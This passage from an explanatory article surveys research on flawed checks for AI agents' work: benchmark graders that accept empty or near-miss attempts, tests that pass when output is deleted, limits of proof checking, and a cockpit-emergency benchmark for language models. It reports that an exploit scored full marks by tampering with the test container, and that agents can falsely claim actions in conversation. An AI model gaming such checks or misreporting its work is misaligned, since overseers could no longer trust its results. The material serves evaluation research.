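In this experiment, tests written by another company's model found the same share of the planted faults as the builder's own tests, and a smaller share than tests the builder's model wrote in a fresh context. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the other company's model may just have been worse at writing tests.

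The software that runs the tests can itself be faulty. Sion and April's software left out values that some tests needed, and this fault accounted for 282 of the 323 checkers' tests they had first counted as invalid. During the experiment, one builder agent correctly identified the fault as the cause of the failures and left its program unchanged.

### Official tests that accept wrong work

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team from VeriHarness's, examined the official checks for six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most of the six benchmarks use a program to mark each attempt, and one uses a language model.

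The researchers tested the checks on attempts designed to expose weaknesses in the checks. For an airline booking task, for example, they used the correct series of actions, an attempt that did nothing, and near-misses with one step removed or one value changed. They also tried harmless variations that should have passed. They counted a defect only when they saw a check return the wrong verdict on an attempt they had run.

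| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 | Accepted a near-miss, or could not tell a correct result from no action |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 | Gave full marks with part of the correct code change missing |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | The language model changed its verdict on identical input |
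| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 | Accepted a faulty output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | Accepted a faulty output |

The last two counts probably look better than they should, because the researchers could run usable trials on only 33 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 of the TB-Science tasks.

Most defects made the checks too lenient. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, an agent had to assign transactions to customers. The marking program compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction went to "unknown customer". Another program checked a statistical analysis by searching the code for certain text patterns, and it accepted an analysis whose survival times were random numbers.

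On 24 τ²-bench tasks, the correct solution left the airline's database unchanged, so comparing the database before and after could not distinguish that solution from doing nothing. An attempt that did nothing received full marks on 23 of these tasks. A direct check of the state cannot verify anything that leaves no trace in that state, such as what the agent told the customer.

These counts measure how many tasks have a gap in their checks, not how often real agents benefit from one. The researchers built many of the faulty attempts deliberately, to find gaps. An agent trying to do the task might never make the same mistakes, but one under pressure to pass might find the gap. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which an exploit scored 100 per cent on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The tests ran in a container that the agent or its code could alter, and the marking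 program accepted their output without checking it.

Running the attempts settled some questions that reading the code could not. A language model read the marking programs for Agents' Last Exam and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model, told to reject any doubtful case, kept 158. The researchers ran attempts for 70 suspected defects, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the official solution did not get full marks on the researchers' computers.

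*Veritas* mainly aimed to have AI write better checks, but those checks tended to make the opposite error, rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45 per cent of the correct reference solutions. One rule that helped was to trust the recorded state over the conversation, because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without cancelling it. In a banking task, one AI-written check accepted that the agent had verified a customer's identity because the conversation included a date of birth. The *Veritas* check looked in the database for a record of the verification, found none and correctly rejected the attempt.

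### What direct checks leave to judgement

Some tests give the same result when all is well and when there is nothing to check, just as a warning horn is silent both when there is no fault and when it has no power. For example, a test that looks for errors in a file may pass if the agent deletes the file. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 checks of this kind in their own collection of agent software, which they had already reviewed and released. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for the kinds of citation on its approved list, so it never examined an invented case from a series of law reports that wasn't on the list.

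After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through, because the test used the same defects that had guided the repairs. When they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3 per cent got through.

Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, a limitation that a proof checker avoids. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement of what a program must do and a proof that it does so for every possible input. The proof checker then checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof at the first step that doesn't, however persuasive the argument is.

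The statement can still be incomplete. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return its results in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof of this. The statement should also have required the results to contain the same items as the original list, but the proof would not reveal that omission.

Sensors, tests and proof checkers still rely on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they decide what to check and what counts as correct. They can examine that decision carefully once, without a departure time to meet. The check then applies the decision the same way every time, so it also repeats any mistake in it.

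### Whether a machine could replace the monitoring pilot

A monitoring pilot must also notice when a plan is unsafe and take over if the other pilot becomes ill. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025 concluded that present cockpits could not be shown to make this as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checking and the chance that the only pilot on duty might become incapacitated. The agency considered flying an airliner with one pilot for the whole flight even further off.

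*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do part of the monitoring pilot's job in an emergency. The models worked in a simulated cockpit of a light aircraft, either a single-engine Cessna 172S or a twin-engine Piper PA-44. The 73 tasks included restarting a failed engine, dealing with an electrical fire and lowering the landing gear by hand. The model read instruments and set switches while an imaginary pilot flew the aircraft. To succeed, it had to leave every required control in the right state without breaking a safety rule, even briefly.

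Twelve models tried each task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its attempts, and the worst in 12.3 per cent. GPT-5.6-sol completed 53.4 per cent of the tasks all three times. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that figure would have been about 38 per cent. The model's failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, and running it again would catch fewer of them than one would expect from its overall success rate.

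Two-thirds of failed attempts achieved the most important results, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the model had completed in another attempt at the same task. These omissions look like the memory slips that checklists are meant to catch, and a sensing checklist could have flagged many of them.

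The models had no emergency handbook or checklist, so their scores probably understate how well they could do with the material a pilot would have. The experiment also provides little evidence about cross-checking, because the imaginary pilot gave an instruction at the start and then did nothing that the model could correct. Yuan and colleagues called the model the monitoring pilot, but its job was to carry out procedures.

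Some failures came from mistaken reasoning, which a reminder might not fix. One model treated an active electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that had gone out. Another restored electrical power but left the standby battery off, because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure. The researchers studied the reasoning of four models. In four of the 12 types of emergency, at least three of those models gave the same kind of plausible but wrong reason for departing from the aircraft's handbook. Even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in only 40 per cent of its attempts at those emergencies, compared with 80 per cent on other tasks that were equally hard for the weakest models.
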